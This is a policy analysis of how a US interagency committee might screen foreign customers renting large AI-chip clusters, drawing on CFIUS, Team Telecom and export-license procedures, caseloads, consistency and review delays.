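A capacity threshold for frontier training can again be taken from the AI Diffusion Rule, although Commerce rescinded most of that rule in November 2026. According to a summary on the legal site JD Supra, shipments to close US allies above 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, required a certificate to the Bureau of Industry and Security in advance. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in six months, so 253,000,000 TPP is a reasonable threshold.

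Renting 16,000 H100s for three years would cost about $840 million. Even if all the disrupted business came from orders that size, there would be only 15 orders, or 60 after multiplying by four. Since much of the money presumably went to smaller orders, 20 foreign customers is a reasonable working estimate.

### Repeat reviews

Customers will need to be reviewed more than once. The 2024 proposal allowed for this in its rules on reporting model training. DWT notes that a provider would have had to report an initially harmless arrangement if a later change meant it could result in training a covered model.

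CFIUS also reviews many deals more than once. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, 37 before the year ended, so the 207 notices probably represented about 170 deals. Investors from China filed the most notices, 33, but those from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada each had more deals when CFIUS counted each deal once. Chinese deals seem to be refiled more often, and the same might well be true of cases involving the cloud customers who worry officials most.

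One simple rule would be to review a large customer again whenever it doubles its computing. If that happens once a year on average, each large customer produces two cases in its first year, the initial review and one repeat. The rule would make little sense for small accounts, where doubling might mean adding a second server, so the estimate below assumes that one in five small accounts needs a second review, for instance because its owner has changed.

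CFIUS is trying to reduce repeated work with its Known Investor pilot program, which collects detailed information from foreign investors before they file a particular deal. A cloud committee could keep similar files on regular customers and focus later reviews on what had changed.

### How many staff the reviews would need

The natural comparison for a cloud committee's staffing is the Treasury's Office of Investment Security, which runs CFIUS from day to day. The CFIUS report doesn't give the office's headcount or budget, but it does say that the office wants to grow and that in 2025 it set up a branch of scientists, engineers and data specialists to work on reviews. A cloud committee would need similar specialists from the start.

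For fiscal year 2024, Congress put $21 million into a dedicated CFIUS fund, which the Treasury can share with the other member agencies. At $200,000 a person, including overhead, that would pay for about 105 people. The agencies also use their own budgets, so the true total could be considerably higher.

If a full committee review takes 400 hours across all the agencies and one person works 1,800 hours a year, CFIUS's 347 filings in 2025 would have occupied about 77 people full-time. That is at least compatible with the size of the fund, since CFIUS staff also monitor old agreements and look for unreported deals. A lighter check by one official, at ten hours per customer, would take one fortieth of the time.

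| Trigger | Customers or new accounts | Cases in the first year, with repeats | Staff for full reviews | Staff for ten-hour checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new foreign account | 25,000 | 30,000 | 6,700 | 170 |
| 12,000,000 TPP | 250 | 500 | 110 | 3 |
| 253,000,000 TPP | 20 | 40 | 9 | Less than 1 |

The uncertainty is large in every row. Commerce's range for new accounts would produce 2,400 to 2.2 million cases. At 12,000,000 TPP, varying the assumed average order size gives about 130 to 2,500 cases, which would need 30 to 560 staff for full reviews. At the frontier threshold, 5 to 60 customers would mean 10 to 120 cases and at most 27 staff.

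### Where a committee could review each customer

Joint review of every foreign account is not feasible. Even the lowest estimate, 2,400 cases, is about seven times what CFIUS handled in 2025, and most of the accounts would belong to people running websites. The only realistic way to screen that many accounts is for providers to run automated identity checks and for officials to step in when there is evidence against someone. Most of the cyberattack problem would have to be handled this way too.

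At the frontier threshold, a committee could review every customer individually. Forty cases would be about a ninth of CFIUS's caseload, and a staff of nine or even 27 would be small for a federal office. Each order is also worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so neither the cloud provider nor the customer is likely to abandon one over a questionnaire.

The 12,000,000 TPP level is the difficult one because full reviews of all foreign customers would need more people than CFIUS's filings do on the same assumptions. The agencies would more or less have to build a second CFIUS. Two alternatives would need fewer staff. The committee could review only customers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the countries the November rule covers, which would mean about 126 cases and 28 staff. Or one agency could do a ten-hour check on every customer and send the worst tenth to the committee, which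 would need about 14 people in total. The second option resembles the way CFIUS narrows thousands of possible unreported deals down to a few dozen inquiries, and it would catch some customers that the headquarters test misses, such as the Singapore start-up backed by Chinese funds. It would also give the screening agency a great deal of power over what the others see.

These numbers will soon be out of date if the thresholds stay fixed. If every customer's computing doubles each year, and customers half as large are about twice as numerous, then the number above any fixed threshold also doubles each year. The 250 customers above 12,000,000 TPP would become 2,000 in three years, far too many for full reviews. The 20 above the frontier threshold would become 160, still fewer than the number of cases CFIUS had in 2025. Raising the threshold would keep the caseload down, but better training methods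 also let developers do more with the same chips, so a higher threshold could miss models that officials would want to know about. For this reason, the 2023 paper on customer checks recommends that the government periodically reassess the threshold with the cloud companies.

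## How several agencies reach one decision, and how consistent the decisions are

A committee that reviewed even 40 cloud customers a year would sometimes disagree and need a way to reach a decision. CFIUS works by consensus and sends deadlocked cases to the President, while Team Telecom votes. For export licenses, which already cover AI chips, Commerce decides after hearing from three other departments, any of which can appeal.

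### One CFIUS case, from assignment to close

Suppose a fund owned by a foreign government wants to buy an American company whose data centers host systems for some federal agencies. Once the parties file a notice, the Treasury picks another CFIUS member to lead the case with it, normally the one that knows the business best. For this deal, that might be Defense or Homeland Security. The co-leads question the companies, write most of the analysis and negotiate any conditions. The other members can read the file and ask their own questions.

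The Director of National Intelligence has 30 days to assess the threat from the buyer, and must point out where the intelligence agencies lack information. A worrying assessment isn't enough to stop the deal. Before CFIUS can impose conditions or refer a deal to the President, its regulations require an analysis in three parts:

- The threat is the buyer's intent and capability to harm national security.
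- The vulnerability is whatever makes the American business a useful means of doing so. Here, technicians at the data centers might be able to reach government files.
- The consequence is the damage that could follow if the buyer exploited the vulnerability.

A hostile buyer can therefore get clearance for a business with nothing sensitive in it.

The threat analysis would carry over to cloud customers with little change, since the intelligence agencies can ask much the same questions about a company that rents chips as about one that buys a data center. Vulnerability is harder to assess, because a customer that trains a dangerous model is using the service as the provider intended, not exploiting a weakness in the provider's business. Reviewers would have to ask what the customer could build only with that much computing, and their answers would go out of date quickly.

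If the members agree that no security concerns remain, senior officials certify this and CFIUS closes the case. A member that disagrees has no formal veto, but it has considerable power to delay the case. Under the regulations, any voting member can force an investigation after the first 45 days by stating that the deal threatens national security and that nothing has mitigated the threat. According to CFIUS's report on 2025, deals that involve critical infrastructure or foreign government control go to investigation even without such a statement, unless CFIUS determines that they won't impair national security.

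After the investigation, the Committee sends the case to the President if it recommends a prohibition, can't agree on a recommendation, or wants the President to decide. If the members are split, the Treasury Secretary's report must set out their differing views. The President then has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Few cases reach the President. The law firm HSF Kramer counts two referrals in 2025, two presidential decisions in 2024 and none in the three years before that. Companies that expect a refusal usually abandon the deal first.

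### Team Telecom's vote

Executive Order 13913 gave Team Telecom a more definite procedure. The Director of National Intelligence writes a threat assessment for every application, again within 30 days. A department that proposes a refusal or conditions has to support the proposal with a written risk analysis, and the committee needs credible evidence of a risk. Senior officials from the three member departments try to reach a consensus. If they fail, the department heads decide by majority vote. The Attorney General breaks ties, which could arise only if a member abstained or the President appointed a fourth member.

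The eleven advisors have 21 days to object to the recommendations on which they have a say. An objection leads to another round of talks, and if those fail, only the three members vote. After a contested vote, the Attorney General must tell the President who opposed the recommendation. The FCC gets the recommendation at least 15 days after that, which gives the President time to intervene.

The FCC usually defers to the security departments on national security, and it can receive classified evidence that the applicant never sees.

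This arrangement has some appeal for the cloud because three departments could clear an ordinary customer without assembling a dozen, and the wider group would join only for serious cases. But the committee would need a licensing agency to advise. BIS is the obvious candidate if Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. However, BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which would have its own view of the customer, so advising BIS would work differently from advising the FCC.

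### The shared review that already covers AI chips

President Clinton set up the current process for export licenses in Executive Order 12981, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the section of the export regulations on license applications, gives each step a deadline:

| Step | Who decides | Days allowed |
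|---|---|---|
| Commerce checks the application and refers it | BIS | 9 |
| Defense, Energy and State make recommendations | BIS, if all agree | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, a Commerce civil servant | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote; a Commerce political appointee chairs | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote; the Commerce Secretary chairs | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
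| The President | The President | 5 to appeal |

The steps add up to 90 days, the limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President.

A department that wants to refuse a license must give reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. If it does not send a recommendation with reasons within 30 days, BIS treats it as having no objection. CFIUS has no such rule for its members, who must all be satisfied before the Committee clears a deal. For a cloud committee with hundreds of cases, the 30-day default would keep one overworked department from holding up every customer. It would also let risky customers through whenever the department with the relevant expertise fell behind.

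Appeals also become harder to bring at higher levels. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first, and the head of the department must sign the next two. Few cases are appealed. In Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021), Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, estimates that about 1 percent of applications reached it and that departments appealed 5 to 10 percent of its decisions. In 2024, a member of Congress put the volume at nearly 40,000 applications a year. At Kim's rates, that would mean about 400 Operating Committee cases and 20 to 40 appeals a year.

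Applications for AI chips would probably produce more disputes than that. Kim recalls that the caseload grew sharply after Commerce restricted exports to Huawei and other Chinese companies, because the new rules didn't make clear what officials should approve. The rule of November 2026 calls for case-by-case review of data centers that serve Chinese customers, which leaves officials at least as much room to disagree.

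### Does Commerce's chair have too much power?

The chair of the Operating Committee isn't bound by a majority of the departments, except on a few subjects such as commercial satellites and jet engine parts. Representative McCormick, a Georgia Republican, criticized this arrangement in a House debate (Congressional Record, *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process*, 2024), saying that Commerce has both the chair and a seat and may be using them to override the other departments.

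McCormick's main statistic is a 60 percent increase in decisions without consensus between fiscal years 2017 and 2019, which doesn't support the claim that Commerce ignored the other agencies 60 percent of the time. An increase from 10 such decisions to 16 would also be 60 percent. A more relevant figure is that in over 10 percent of cases, the chair apparently took a position that only one other member supported.

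Kim defends the chair as a neutral official who applies the rules as a judge would, and says that most of the chair's decisions followed unanimous recommendations. Only disputed cases go to the committee, so the departments presumably came to agree after discussing them. Kim says that when the chair went against Defense, the facts or the regulations didn't support a refusal. Kim made those decisions and so has an interest in defending them.

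McCormick's bill would have required a majority vote on licenses for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, with the chair deciding if there was no majority. The House passed it in 2024, but it didn't become law. In June 2026, McCormick's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed the same change again. The reform is smaller than the speeches suggest, because four departments vote, and Commerce and one ally could still force a 2–2 tie, which Commerce's own chair would break. The bill would change the result only when three departments opposed the chair.

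### The case for deciding together

The least controversial argument for involving several agencies is that each brings different intelligence and expertise. Defense knows what a chip could do for a foreign military, Energy knows about nuclear weapons work, and State knows the country. Kim and McCormick agree on this, although they disagree about who should make the final decision.

Companies might also benefit from a single answer. The Department of Justice says the 2020 order gave telecom applicants more clarity and reliability. Giving the decision to one agency would also produce a single answer, and may work better than having several agencies share it. In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a single licensing agency for all exports, partly to make decisions more consistent and to spare companies the confusion of dealing with several, but Congress never created it.

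Recent events have most strengthened the argument that other departments can restrain one with commercial interests. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that favors tighter controls on China, promotes two bills along these lines. One would let State, Defense and Energy propose new export controls and put them to a vote within 30 days. The other would require the departments to review the letters BIS sends to tell particular companies that they need a license.

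Officials had been fighting over Chinese access to chips for months when BIS issued the November 2026 rule. According to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), the heads of the Treasury, Defense, State and the trade representative's office wanted controls on companies they suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, including Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was the only holdout. President Trump approved action in May, in August and again on November 5, after the group took the dispute to the Oval Office, but Commerce still hadn't acted six days later. The account relies on six unnamed sources, and Commerce denies that the Treasury Secretary confronted Lutnick.

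If the account is right, four agencies and the President agreed, but Commerce could still delay the controls because only it could issue them. The deadlines in the license process did not help because they apply to license applications, not to new restrictions. Giving other agencies seats on a cloud committee would not fix this unless the committee's decisions took effect without further action by Commerce.

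The license process hasn't always restrained Commerce either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, relays a report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals and sometimes told them to approve exports over other departments' objections. The news site The Information broke the story, citing two people with knowledge of the matter. Departments that objected could have appealed, but it isn't clear from the report whether any did. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026), in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips*, describe similar complaints that Commerce cleared Chinese companies to handle the chips despite concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies. Pooling intelligence helps only if someone can make the deciding department consider it.

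### The case against

Representative Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat, told the House in the same 2024 debate that any of the four departments could block a license decision by escalating it. She thought this gave each department too much power to obstruct, and she supported McCormick's bill because it would let the chair break ties, which she expected to reduce the number of appeals. The other sponsor backed the bill for nearly the opposite reason, that Commerce had too much power. They can both be right, since Commerce wins many disputes at the first level but a determined department can still delay the outcome.

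Kim has a related worry about reforms that would let a single department's view prevail. Defense is responsible for military risk and has little reason to weigh the cost to an American company whose Chinese customer can buy an equivalent elsewhere. If Defense could veto any cloud customer, it would probably veto many.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Gates complained in 2010 that export authority was scattered across the government, and the November 2026 rule is a fair example. BIS issued the rule and answers questions about it, but announced that others wrote it. If an exporter complains to BIS that the threshold is badly designed, BIS may reply that the Treasury chose it.

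Finally, shared decisions can end up with the White House. Kim explains that the Operating Committee leaves disputes to civil servants first to keep politics out of them, and political appointees come in only on appeal. But every escalation process ends with the President, and a case that gets that far can depend on an election or a trade negotiation. This risk is small for routine cloud customers, but it's hard to imagine the White House staying out of a Chinese company's request for 16,000 chips.

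### Why outsiders can hardly test consistency

A fair test of consistency would compare two similar customers, or two similar deals, and check whether they got the same answer. Outsiders have almost nothing to compare for CFIUS, because it keeps its files confidential and publishes no reasons for clearing a deal or demanding conditions. It also judges each case on its own facts, so it can attribute nearly any difference between two outcomes to a detail nobody else knows.

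The annual statistics don't show whether CFIUS decides similar cases consistently. HSF Kramer notes that CFIUS cleared about 78 percent of declarations in 2024 and 67 percent in 2025, while its requests for a full notice rose from 17 to 36. CFIUS may have become stricter, the deals may have been riskier, or the staff may have been short of time after the government shutdown. CFIUS warns against reading trends into its figures.

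Some of this secrecy is justified, because companies hand over trade secrets and a published explanation could reveal an intelligence source. Team Telecom has similar confidentiality rules, but it may share what it learns with CFIUS when both review the same deal. The Department of Justice describes the two reviews as independent, even though all three Team Telecom members also sit on CFIUS. The same departments could therefore, in principle, reach different conclusions about the same buyer.

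Export licenses are also confidential, but Congress can make an exception. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced on November 19 that Mast was publishing information on Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell AI chips to China. According to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the approvals covered six months, and some were for companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms.

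Different legal tests apply when one department calls a company military-backed and another approves its chips, although the two decisions look inconsistent. A place on the Pentagon's list doesn't in itself prohibit exports to a company, and Defense could also have opposed these licenses during the referral process. Comparing listed companies that got licenses with those that didn't would be a better test of consistency.

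The best evidence of inconsistency comes from Kim, an insider. Kim lists "inconsistent decisions on prior similar cases" and buyers with a mixed licensing history among the usual reasons a dispute reaches the Operating Committee. Some of the committee's rulings became precedents, while it treated others as one-offs. Kim says even experienced exporters can only guess how the departments will vote.

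### Nippon Steel: one deal, two answers

Two presidents decided on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel within six months of each other, which is about as close as CFIUS has come to a public experiment.

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share, or about $14 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. President Biden said in March 2024, long before CFIUS finished its review, that U.S. Steel should remain in American ownership, and Donald Trump, then a candidate, promised to block the deal. U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, which both parties badly wanted to win that November.

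CFIUS wrote to Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel at the end of August 2024. It was concerned that Nippon Steel, as the new owner, might cut American steel production, which could hurt industries that matter to national security, and might be less supportive of tariffs against foreign steel. It didn't accuse Nippon Steel of spying or of ties to a hostile government. The companies withdrew their notice and refiled it in September, which moved the deadline past the election.

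Press reports described the trade representative's office as the main opponent of the purchase, while officials at State and Defense saw little security risk. Nippon Steel offered the government a veto over cuts in production capacity, but the Committee's members disagreed about whether its commitments would work. On December 23, CFIUS told Biden that it couldn't reach a consensus, and he prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025. His order used the statute's wording, citing credible evidence that Nippon Steel might take action that threatened national security, but didn't describe that evidence.

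The companies sued three days later, arguing that Biden had decided for political reasons and that the review had been a sham. The court never ruled on these claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered CFIUS to review the deal again and to report each member agency's position and reasons. On June 13, he amended Biden's order to let the purchase go ahead if the companies signed a national security agreement. The deal closed on June 18 at the original $55 a share.

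Nippon Steel promised about $11 billion of investment by 2028. The government got a "golden share", which gives it a say over decisions such as moving the headquarters or production abroad and closing certain plants. The chief executive and most of the board must be American citizens.

The second decision could be consistent with the first if the new conditions removed the risk that Biden had identified. Those conditions went further than the December 2024 offer, especially on investment. But Biden could have negotiated for more, and the buyer, the seller, the steel mills and the intelligence on Japan were essentially the same. The change of president seems to explain much more of the result than any change in the risk.

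Because CFIUS works by consensus and its members disagreed, it sent the case to the president without a recommendation, and the outcome depended on who held office. A cloud committee that required consensus would handle its hardest cases the same way. A voting rule like Team Telecom's would at least have produced a recommendation, which a president who disagreed would have had to overrule openly. The case doesn't show that CFIUS is inconsistent in ordinary cases, most of which never reach a president.

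### Ralls: what the government must tell a company it refuses

Ralls was an American company with two Chinese owners, both executives at the Sany Group, a Chinese maker of machinery and wind turbines. In March 2012, Ralls bought four small companies with the rights to build wind farms in Oregon. The sites were in and around restricted airspace that the US Navy used for training. Ralls did not file a notice with CFIUS until June.

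CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and keep off the sites. On September 28, President Obama prohibited the deal and gave the company 90 days to sell. Neither CFIUS nor the President told Ralls what evidence they had relied on.

Ralls sued. One of its complaints was about consistency, since other wind farms near the same airspace also had foreign-made turbines. The trial court dismissed that claim because the statute bars courts from reviewing the President's findings. Ralls did better on procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had property rights in the projects under state law, and that the government had taken them without due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. The government had to give Ralls three things:

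- notice of the action it was taking
- access to the unclassified evidence behind it
- a chance to rebut that evidence

The court rejected the government's argument that Ralls had given up these rights by buying first and filing later. But it did not require the government to disclose classified evidence, and it did not question the President's conclusion that the wind farms were a threat. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

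The judgment makes it harder for CFIUS to refuse a deal without giving the parties an explanation. It doesn't make decisions more consistent from case to case, because a company can rebut the evidence about itself but can't find out how CFIUS treated other companies. When nearly all the evidence is classified, the company may not learn much about its own case either.

### What a refused cloud customer could expect

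Under the November 2026 rule, a refused customer might hear nothing official, because Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules require notice only to the applicant, which is the exporter or the data center. The notice gives the legal basis for the refusal, the specific considerations behind it as far as national security allows, and any changes that might lead BIS to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its decision, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

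The appeal goes to the Under Secretary who runs BIS, the same bureau that made the decision. The regulations let anyone directly harmed by a decision appeal, so a cloud customer could try, provided the data center told it about the decision in time.

Courts offer little more, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts license decisions from the law that normally lets judges strike down an agency's decision as arbitrary. Constitutional claims like the one in *Ralls* are still possible, but a foreign customer may not have one. The appeals court that decided *Ralls* held in 1999 that a foreign organization with neither property nor presence in the United States has no due process rights. A company in Kuala Lumpur that has only asked a provider in Virginia for a quote would almost certainly have none.

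An existing customer has a better argument, particularly if it has paid in advance or keeps its data and models on American servers. It could say that the prepayment, data and models are its property and that an order cutting off its account takes them away. The government would reply that a cloud contract that the provider can end at short notice is very different from the right to build a wind farm. No court appears to have settled this. An American provider that loses a large contract would have a stronger case, though it may prefer not to sue an agency whose licenses it needs.

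Being put on Commerce's Entity List could be worse for a customer than being refused, because the list names foreign companies that need a license for American goods and technology. A committee of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides who is on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list. A company can ask to be removed, but under the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, the committee's decision is final and the company cannot appeal it within BIS.

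The FCC has to give telecom companies a written decision, which a court can review, although Executive Order 13913 itself gives them no rights that they can enforce in court. When the FCC revoked China Telecom's American licenses in 2021 on the security departments' recommendation, it published its reasons at length, and the company's court challenge failed the following year. If a cloud committee advised an agency that also had to issue written decisions, customers could read why they were refused, and other customers could compare their own cases. That would suit a large developer that wants a cluster for several years, but publishing the reasons for refusing a suspected hacker would also show the hacker what investigators had noticed.

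## How long reviews take

Even the right decision is of little use to a cloud customer who has already rented chips from someone else. Difficult cases take the existing bodies much longer than their fairly short published averages suggest, and those cases would be the main reason to have a committee on cloud customers.

### The legal deadlines

| Review | Days allowed | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
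| CFIUS declaration | 30 | CFIUS accepts the declaration |
| CFIUS notice | 45 for a review, then up to 45 for an investigation | CFIUS accepts the notice |
| Team Telecom | 120 for an initial review, then up to 90 for a second | The Attorney General finds the applicant's answers complete |
| Export license | 90 | Commerce registers the application |

CFIUS can extend an investigation by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. With that extension and the President's 15 days to decide, a single notice can take up to 120 days under the legal deadlines. Under Executive Order 13913, Team Telecom does a second assessment when its standard conditions wouldn't address the risk, so an application can take 210 days. The license deadline comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications*.

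The agencies have some control over when their review clocks start. This matters most for Team Telecom, which can delay the start by asking more questions.

### CFIUS in 2025

CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 30.1 days for declarations, 45.4 days for notices that closed in the review period and 82.8 days for notices that went to an investigation. It says the Committee cleared 67 percent of transactions in the first 30 or 45 days, close to the five-year figure of about 70 percent in the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

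The 67 percent is probably a share of deals rather than filings, with the Committee counting each deal once. CFIUS cleared 92 declarations, and about 90 notices closed during the review period, which makes 182 of 347 filings, or 52 percent. Excluding the 37 notices that parties refiled within the year and the 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice leaves 274, and 182 is 66 percent of that.

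The median for investigations was 91 days, more than a week above the average. At least half of these notices used the whole 90 days, plus a day or so when the deadline fell on a weekend. The deadline seems to determine how long hard cases take.

These figures leave out three kinds of waiting. The first is the time before CFIUS accepts a filing. CFIUS took an average of 6.87 days to accept a declaration. For notices, it took 5.35 business days to comment on a draft and another 3.44 to accept the formal version. These waits are short, but CFIUS doesn't publish how long the parties spend preparing a notice and revising it after the comments.

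A review can take much longer than its deadline suggests if the parties withdraw their notice and file a new one, which restarts the clock. They can ask to do this when they can't settle the Committee's concerns in time. CFIUS has to approve the withdrawal, and it approved 61 in 2025. Of these, 58 came after an investigation had begun, so about half of the year's 114 investigations ended in a withdrawal. Over the past ten years, the share was 43 percent. In most cases, CFIUS had told the parties that the deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's conditions.

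The parties refiled 51 of the 61. Each new notice counts separately in the averages, so a deal that took 180 days can appear as two 90-day investigations. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimates that parties refiled about a quarter of the deals in 2024. It reports that some lawyers advise clients to allow five to six months. It describes the delays as hard to attribute to any single cause, but mentions coordination between agencies, staffing and politics.

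The third omission is tolling, which stops the legal clock when the government runs out of money. This happened three times to cases filed in 2025:

- October 1 to November 12, 2025, across the government: 43 days
- January 31 to February 3, 2026, at the Treasury and several other member agencies: 4 days
- February 14 to April 30, 2026, at parts of the Department of Homeland Security: 76 days

CFIUS subtracts these 123 days from its averages, so a 45-day review that ran into the autumn shutdown took 88 days but counts as 45 in the statistics. A law firm's summary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), links the funding lapses to the Committee's eight uses of the 15-day extension, which is normally rare.

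The last of the three lapses is the most relevant to a joint committee on cloud customers. Only one member of CFIUS had lost funding, and only for part of its work, but the deadlines stopped for the whole Committee. Under the same rule, each agency that joined a cloud committee would make it more vulnerable to budget disputes.

### Team Telecom and China Mobile

Before 2020, Team Telecom had no deadlines, and the FCC usually waited for its advice. There appears to be no published average for the length of its reviews, either before 2020 or since.

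China Mobile had perhaps the longest wait. In September 2011, the company, which the Chinese government controls, applied through an American subsidiary for permission to provide international telecommunications service. The security departments didn't recommend a refusal until July 2018, and the FCC refused the application in May 2019, seven years and eight months after it was filed. The departments argued that Beijing could use the company for espionage, and they thought conditions wouldn't help because the departments would have to trust the company to comply.

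The delay did little obvious harm to security, since China Mobile couldn't offer the service while it waited. When an applicant needs permission first, a slow review mostly hurts the applicant, and officials have less reason to hurry. A cloud customer who could use the chips during the review would instead have a strong reason to prolong it.

Under the 2020 deadlines, Team Telecom would have had to make a recommendation on China Mobile within 210 days of receiving complete answers, but the deadlines don't limit how long it takes to get those answers. In August 2020, Google and Facebook applied to use an undersea cable to Taiwan and the Philippines, after Team Telecom opposed their original plan to connect it to Hong Kong. Team Telecom recommended approval 16 months later, in December 2021.

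Team Telecom, for example, is reviewing a joint venture that T-Mobile, which is majority-owned by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, is forming to take over two fiber providers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Team Telecom Probes T-Mobile's $2B Oak Hill Fiber Deal* (2026), the Justice Department told the FCC on August 7 that the review had begun, and the FCC won't act until it ends. If the review period started that day, the initial review was due by December 5, 2026, and a second assessment could last until March 5, 2027.

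### Export licenses

Export licensing is currently the slowest of these processes, and it is the one that the November 2026 rule applies to data centers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days per application in 2025 and 60 in 2024. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023. Reviews took longer in 2025 even though the bureau processed fewer applications, about 30,500 compared with the 37,943 that Marine Link reports for fiscal 2023.

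Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS surveyed companies in early 2026 for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*. Of those that answered, 56 percent reported that reviews took more than 180 days on average, and only 22 percent reported averages within the 90-day limit. The survey had 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor firms, and companies with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply. Another industry survey, the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), describes applications pending for one to two years.

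The official average and the surveys can both be accurate, because the bureau's 62-day average covers only applications it has processed. An application that has been waiting for two years doesn't count until officials decide it. If they clear the easy cases and leave the hard ones pending, the average can stay low while the backlog grows. Review times also depend on the type of product. Industry data in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* put the average for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan at 76 days in the first half of 2025.

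The bureau says it has ended the "rubber-stamping" of the Biden administration, and closer scrutiny may well account for some of the added time. But several companies told CSIS that applications for China appeared to be stuck at the final approval stage until the bureau's leadership settled its policy. In a July 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, cites reports that the bureau is holding routine applications indefinitely (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She also notes that Commerce has lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and asks whether the committees that settle disputes between departments still meet regularly.

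If these accounts are right, the worst delays seem to come inside Commerce, after the 30 days that other departments have to respond, so the number of agencies with a say isn't the main problem. In the US-China Business Council survey, 30 percent of respondents thought the bureau largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for the other export control agencies. Letting Commerce alone decide on cloud customers wouldn't necessarily make decisions faster.

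The backlog could soon cause trouble for data centers, because the November rule requires operators with existing services to have a license by February 17, 2027. At the 2025 average of 62 days, they would have to apply by December 17. Companies that export mainly to China told CSIS they waited a median of 210 days. At that pace, an operator that applied on November 19, the day the rule took effect, would get its answer on June 17, four months after the deadline.

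In April 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to require license decisions within 90 days, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. The regulations already set a 90-day limit, but applicants don't automatically get a license when it passes. The bill's reports to Congress and independent audit are probably more useful than its deadline, because they could show how many applications are waiting and for how long.

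### How quickly customers buy computing

Customers can arrange small rentals in minutes, and even fairly large orders can be quick. In 2024, Amazon let customers reserve up to 512 H100s through its website, about two thirds of the November rule's threshold of roughly 758. Start dates could be up to eight weeks away. A 30-day assessment would fit into an eight-week wait, but a CFIUS investigation wouldn't.

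A 90-day review might add little delay to a large order, such as one for 16,000 H100s worth about $840 million over three years, provided the customer filed early. The review could run while the two sides negotiated price, delivery and what happens if the chips fail, which would probably take months. The provider might also have to buy the hardware and find the electricity. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to build a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, which the industry regarded as astonishingly fast.

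Waiting is expensive if the chips are already installed and idle. At $2 an hour each, 16,000 H100s bring in $768,000 a day, so holding them idle for a 90-day review would cost about $69 million in lost revenue. A provider will either charge the customer for the reservation or rent the chips to someone who doesn't need a review.

### A large order that goes through twice

Suppose a Singapore company wants those 16,000 chips and has to go through a committee that has CFIUS's deadlines and handles paperwork at CFIUS's average speed in 2025. The company needs two weeks to revise its draft. The agencies can't agree on conditions in time, so the company withdraws on the last day of the investigation and refiles immediately.

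| Step | Days | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Committee comments on the draft | 8 | 8 |
| Company revises and files | 14 | 22 |
| Committee accepts the notice | 5 | 27 |
| First review | 45 | 72 |
| First investigation, then withdrawal | 45 | 117 |
| Committee accepts the new notice | 5 | 122 |
| Second review | 45 | 167 |
| Second investigation | 45 | 212 |

If the committee clears the order at the end of the second review, the company will have waited five and a half months, in line with what lawyers tell CFIUS clients to expect. A full second investigation would extend the wait to seven months, and a shutdown like the one in autumn 2025 would bring the total to 255 days. The official statistics would show two 90-day investigations.

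Seven months is a long time in AI, and a company that isn't sure it will be approved may prefer a provider outside the United States from the start. A wait that long would probably lose the provider an order of 758 chips, worth about $13 million a year.

Provisional access could shorten the wait. The FCC gave Google temporary permission to use the Taiwan section of its cable in 2020, before Team Telecom had finished its review. A provider can also shut off a cloud account far more easily than CFIUS can unwind a merger.

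But the customer may need only a short period of access. If the work spread efficiently over 16,000 chips, a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take a little more than a week, and the customer could then download the finished model. Shutting off the account after that would achieve little. It would be safer to let the customer start with fewer chips than would trigger a review, which it could rent without permission anyway, and to release the rest after clearance.

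### The Known Investor Program

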